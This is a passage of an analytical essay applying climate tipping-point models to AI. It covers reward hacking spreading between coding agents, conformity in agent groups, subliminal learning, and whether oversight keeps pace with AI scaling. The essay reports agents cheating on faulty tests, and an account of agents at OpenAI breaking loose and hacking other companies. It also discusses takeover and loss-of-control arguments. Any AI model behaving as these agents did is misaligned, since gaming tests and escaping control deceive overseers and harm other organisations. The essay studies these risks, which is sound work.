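Forking words resemble N-tipping in that most substitutions have little effect but a few lead to a lasting change. However, a sampled word stays in the text and is part of the model's input for every later word, so the disturbance is permanent. Many answers also start with the conclusion undecided, in which case a word settles the outcome rather than overturning a settled one. To look for escape, an experimenter could start from answers that had already settled on a conclusion, vary how randomly the model picks its words, and measure how long the conclusion lasts.

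### Cheating that spreads between agents

Words written by one model can also become input for another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents to report any problem they could not solve and not to tailor their code to the tests. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected.

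When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those whose record contained only honest work. The table shows how much the rate depended on what the agent could read. All the figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, but they come from separate experiments with different sets of problems.

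| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| the problem alone | 7% |
| a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| a record with one accepted cheat | 96% |
| an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| a new problem, in the same conversation as an earlier accepted cheat | 70% |
| a new problem, with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |

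The last two rows test whether the habit outlasts its cause. In both, the record for the new problem was empty. The comparison rate of 32% comes from agents whose first problem also had an empty record. The habit clearly carried over within one conversation, but the agent's input had not returned to normal, because it still included the earlier problem and the cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank to 7 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 168 agents in each group.

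For a single agent, then, the record of an accepted cheat acts as a forcing in the sense used for climate and training, a lasting change of input rather than a passing disturbance. The weights stay the same, and the agent's behaviour mostly returns to its usual level once the cheat is out of view. The response also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

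A group of agents could still have a second lasting state, because cheating programs from one round become input for the next. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each shown the previous programs of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the others in 2%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The planted agent never stopped cheating, so the experiment cannot show whether cheating would continue without it. Replacing that agent with an honest one halfway through would test this.

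Evidence from a real swarm of agents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board on which exploits spread unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been inclined to cheat before they read it. Vaid's experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter planted the records and chose which ones each agent saw.

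### Groups with two stable opinions

In small groups, chance can decide which of two conventions wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. With one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Random early choices average out in a large group, so increasing the group size works like reducing the noise. But the agents began with empty memories, so chance influenced which basin a group first settled into and did not drive a settled group out of one.

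De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closer to the conditions for N-tipping. In their simulations, a randomly chosen agent sees the opinions of all the others and states which of two opinions it supports. Agents have no memory of earlier rounds. If m is the share that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first is close to

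P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own preference. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, the group has two stable states, one of which goes against the model's preference. For example, with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the group can settle at m = 0.97 or m = −0.93, and the threshold between them lies at −0.20.

For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about 100 opinion pairs met this condition. De Marzo and colleagues also started groups of nine different models with a large majority for the disfavoured opinion. The formula correctly separated cases where that majority lasted from those where the group returned to its preference. "Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opinion it would not normally favour, not that it does anything harmful.

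The experiment demonstrated B-tipping. Adding 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 removed the old state at a fold. The group switched and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. Without stubborn agents, only the randomness of individual choices could carry a settled group across the threshold.

The formula for P predicts how long that will take. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the exponent for escape from the disfavoured state is about 0.158 times the number of agents.

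| Number of agents | Exponential factor in the average wait |
|---|---|
| 20 | 23 |
| 50 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 7 million |

De Marzo and colleagues did not measure these waits, but small groups should switch often enough for an experimenter to count. Changing group size is also a better control than changing how randomly each model picks its words, which hardly affected the agents' choices over the range tested. An experimenter would have to measure β and h again at each size, because agents may respond differently to a longer list of opinions. If the logarithm of the average wait then rose in proportion to the number of agents, as predicted, these groups would meet all the conditions for N-tipping.

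## The pace of AI scaling: what could fail to keep up

AI developers make stronger models largely by *scaling*, or training each new model with more computing power, more data and usually more weights. Scale looks like a forcing, so raising it too fast might tip the models' behaviour. The main objection is that R-tipping needs a state that persists while conditions change, and a model trained from scratch keeps no state from the previous model.

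### Models without a past

The calendar speed of scaling cannot by itself change what a model trained from scratch does. A ball lags behind a sliding valley because it is still near where it was a moment ago. If a company trains a medium-sized model and then a large one from scratch, the large one has no such earlier position, because it starts from random weights and not from the medium one's. With the same data, code and random seed, it would turn out the same whether the company trained it six months or six years later.

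Behaviour can still change abruptly as models get larger, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment. But such a change happens at a certain size, so slower scaling would only delay it.

A company in a hurry may also filter its data less carefully or skip a test, which may make the resulting model worse. The speed then affects the model through the company's staff, who stay on from one model to the next. Anyone arguing that R-tipping could occur in AI scaling has to identify something that carries over in this way.

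### What one generation passes on

Weights are the most direct thing to carry over from one model to the next. When developers continue training an existing model, as they often do, the evidence on schedules within one run applies, including Liu and Mou's finding that small stages protect a network's ability to learn. However, the speed that matters in that evidence is the change per update, so a company that performs the same updates in a week on more processors gets essentially the same model as one that takes a month.

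Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. A student model can copy habits that are visible in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that it can also pick up traits that are not, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a student on only the numbers, and the student often named cats as its favourite animal.

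This channel now looks unreliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They mostly trained the students with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50% of answers with the same instruction as in training, but in only 13% with no instruction. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has not published how its service trains them, so the LoRA explanation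 may not apply there.

Even if a channel of this kind were reliable, its effect would depend on the number of model generations rather than elapsed time. Five models, each trained on text from the one before, would inherit the same traits whether the sequence took two years or ten. The size of the step between generations might matter, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Calendar time matters when AI helps with AI research, because current models then affect how soon the next ones arrive. But the pace is then partly a product of the system, like the fresh water in the ocean models, rather than an external forcing. Calendar time also matters for the people and institutions that test and oversee AI. Their knowledge, tests and rules persist from one model to the next, and don't necessarily improve faster when the models do. If anything in AI scaling can fail to keep up in the sense of R-tipping,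 it is most plausibly oversight.

### How fast the models are improving

The best evidence on pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

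*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

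Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Models may therefore be accelerating on tasks with checkable answers while improving at a different pace on messier work.

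### The gap between capability and oversight

The lag formula for a sliding valley can illustrate how faster AI scaling might affect oversight. Suppose capability rises at speed r, which widens the gap between what models can do and what overseers know how to check. If overseers close this gap at a rate of k times its size, it settles at r/k, so it doubles when r doubles.

Let one unit of capability be a year's progress at the old pace, and suppose k is 0.5 per year. At the old pace, r is 1 and the gap settles at 2 units. If the pace doubles, the gap grows to about 2.8 units after one year and 3.3 after two, and eventually settles at 4. The overseers are two years behind in both steady states, because the delay is 1/k whatever the pace, but at the doubled pace twice as much changes in those two years.

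This is an illustration. Only r has been estimated, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would by itself put the gap anywhere between 2.2 and 5.8 units. Nobody has measured k or shown that a single number can describe how oversight catches up.

A gap can also grow without tipping, as in Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau's first counterexample, where the lag grew forever without any abrupt change. Oversight could tip only if it recovered more weakly once the gap passed a certain size, as a ball does once it is past the steepest part of the hillside. This could happen if models outgrew the available tests and evaluators learned less from each test, or if evaluators came to rely on AI tools they could no longer check. But AI could also speed up oversight, and if k doubled along with r, the gap would stay the same.

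### Is oversight keeping up?

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that k is not rising as fast as r. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. As part of this work, METR asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models that can write code but not good tests of other models would speed up research more than oversight. But this is only one task, and AI may help evaluators in other ways, such as analysing data.

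Developers' own risk reports have also had problems. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

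In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At twice the old pace, AI would progress as much in that time as it used to in seven months.

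The public also learned late about a serious incident at OpenAI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside the company in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

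These cases show that oversight lags, but not that the lag is growing. Showing growth would require comparing similar delays over several years. The cases also concern how quickly people find out about a problem, and fixing it may take longer.

### Danger from speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) sets out the case that speed is itself a danger. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If AI makes events move fast enough, people will have almost no say in them, and a future that people do not steer is likely to be bad for them. The page compares this to driving, where even perfect brakes do not help if the driver has no time to react. The distance a car covers before the driver brakes is its speed multiplied by the reaction time, which is the lag formula with 1/k as the reaction time.

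AI Impacts also lists objections to the argument. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have, and it should speed up the detection of risks as well as their arrival. It is unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival so far. The argument also seems to apply to many technologies that few people consider threats to humanity. This last objection is weaker against the claim about AI research, because most technologies do not speed up their own development.

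Some developers now make a similar case. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that capabilities may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

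Amodei's argument is about the level of AI capability as well as the speed of scaling. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the problems of stronger ones, but that current models offer plenty to study. This implies that k depends on the level of capability. He also fears that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could cause catastrophic damage, which is a worry about the level itself.

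### Danger from level

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from reaching that level at all. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, illustrates thresholds with nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to an average of 0.99 new ones, a thousand generations leave about 0.004% of the original number. If the average is 1.01, the number grows about 21,000-fold. A little more uranium is enough to cross the threshold, however slowly someone adds it.

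In the terms used for climate, this is a bifurcation. The website suggests that intelligence may have similar thresholds, since human brains are much like chimpanzee brains but three or four times larger. AI that builds better AI could create another threshold. Nobody knows where such thresholds lie, and a single comparison between two species is weak evidence about whether AI has them.

The book's main claim requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, quickly or slowly. The claim does not depend on thresholds, but they matter because they could leave little time between the first clear signs of danger and the danger itself. The website therefore treats a possible fast takeoff as a reason to act early.

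The two positions disagree largely about k in the lag formula, the rate at which people can learn to make more capable AI safe. If k is close to zero, overseers never catch up, so the gap equals all the progress made so far and the speed of scaling affects only when the gap becomes fatal. If k is large, slow enough scaling keeps the gap small at every level of capability.

### What slowing down would achieve

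Slowing down removes a rate hazard but only postpones a level hazard. In the illustration with k at 0.5, suppose oversight fails once the gap exceeds 3 units. It then fails about 17 months after the pace doubles, but never fails at the old pace. Now suppose k is zero and disaster comes at a fixed level 10 units above today's. Disaster then arrives after five years at the doubled pace and ten at the old one.

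Postponement is still valuable if people use the time well, but even supporters of slowing down disagree about how much time they need. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on making AI reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

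Amodei instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That is a short delay for someone worried about the level of AI capability.

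For someone worried about the rate, the pause after each step matters more than the total delay. Each pause has to be long enough for oversight to catch up. METR's review of the July models took more than 90 days to appear. Amodei also proposes having evaluators work inside companies all year, which could be faster.

There are also ways to shrink the gap besides slowing capabilities. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes restraint from progress in safety and better evaluation of risk. In the formula, restraint lowers r and the other two raise k. Halving r and doubling k have the same effect on a rate hazard, but only restraint delays when capabilities reach a dangerous level.

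### Stopping and restarting

Suddenly stopping AI scaling could cause problems of its own, much as quickly reversing the forcing can cause the return tipping that Ritchie and colleagues warn about. Nobody has shown that AI development has the kind of threshold that return tipping requires, so their warning is a reason to ask what a sudden stop would disrupt, but it isn't evidence that stopping would do harm.

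Investment is one thing that could fail to keep up. The forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that progress depends on financial momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" after which progress would be hard to restart. People who want a long halt might welcome that, but it could also cut funding for safety research at AI companies.

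One company might also stop while the rest continue. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that careful companies should not stop unilaterally without a plan for a continuing race. If no global pause is possible, it recommends that they keep their lead and use it at the last moment for safety research with the most capable models. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replies that a better-designed pause avoids much of this problem. The company would move its capability researchers to safety and product work, and would resume training if its competitors did not follow.

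The effect of a halt also depends on how it ends. In the illustration, a one-year halt at the doubled pace shrinks the gap from 4 units to 2.4. But if chips and ideas kept accumulating during the halt, and the two units of postponed progress arrived at once when it ended, the gap would jump to 4.4, larger than before the halt. How much progress would build up is unknown. Lifting the halt in stages would give overseers time to absorb the built-up progress.
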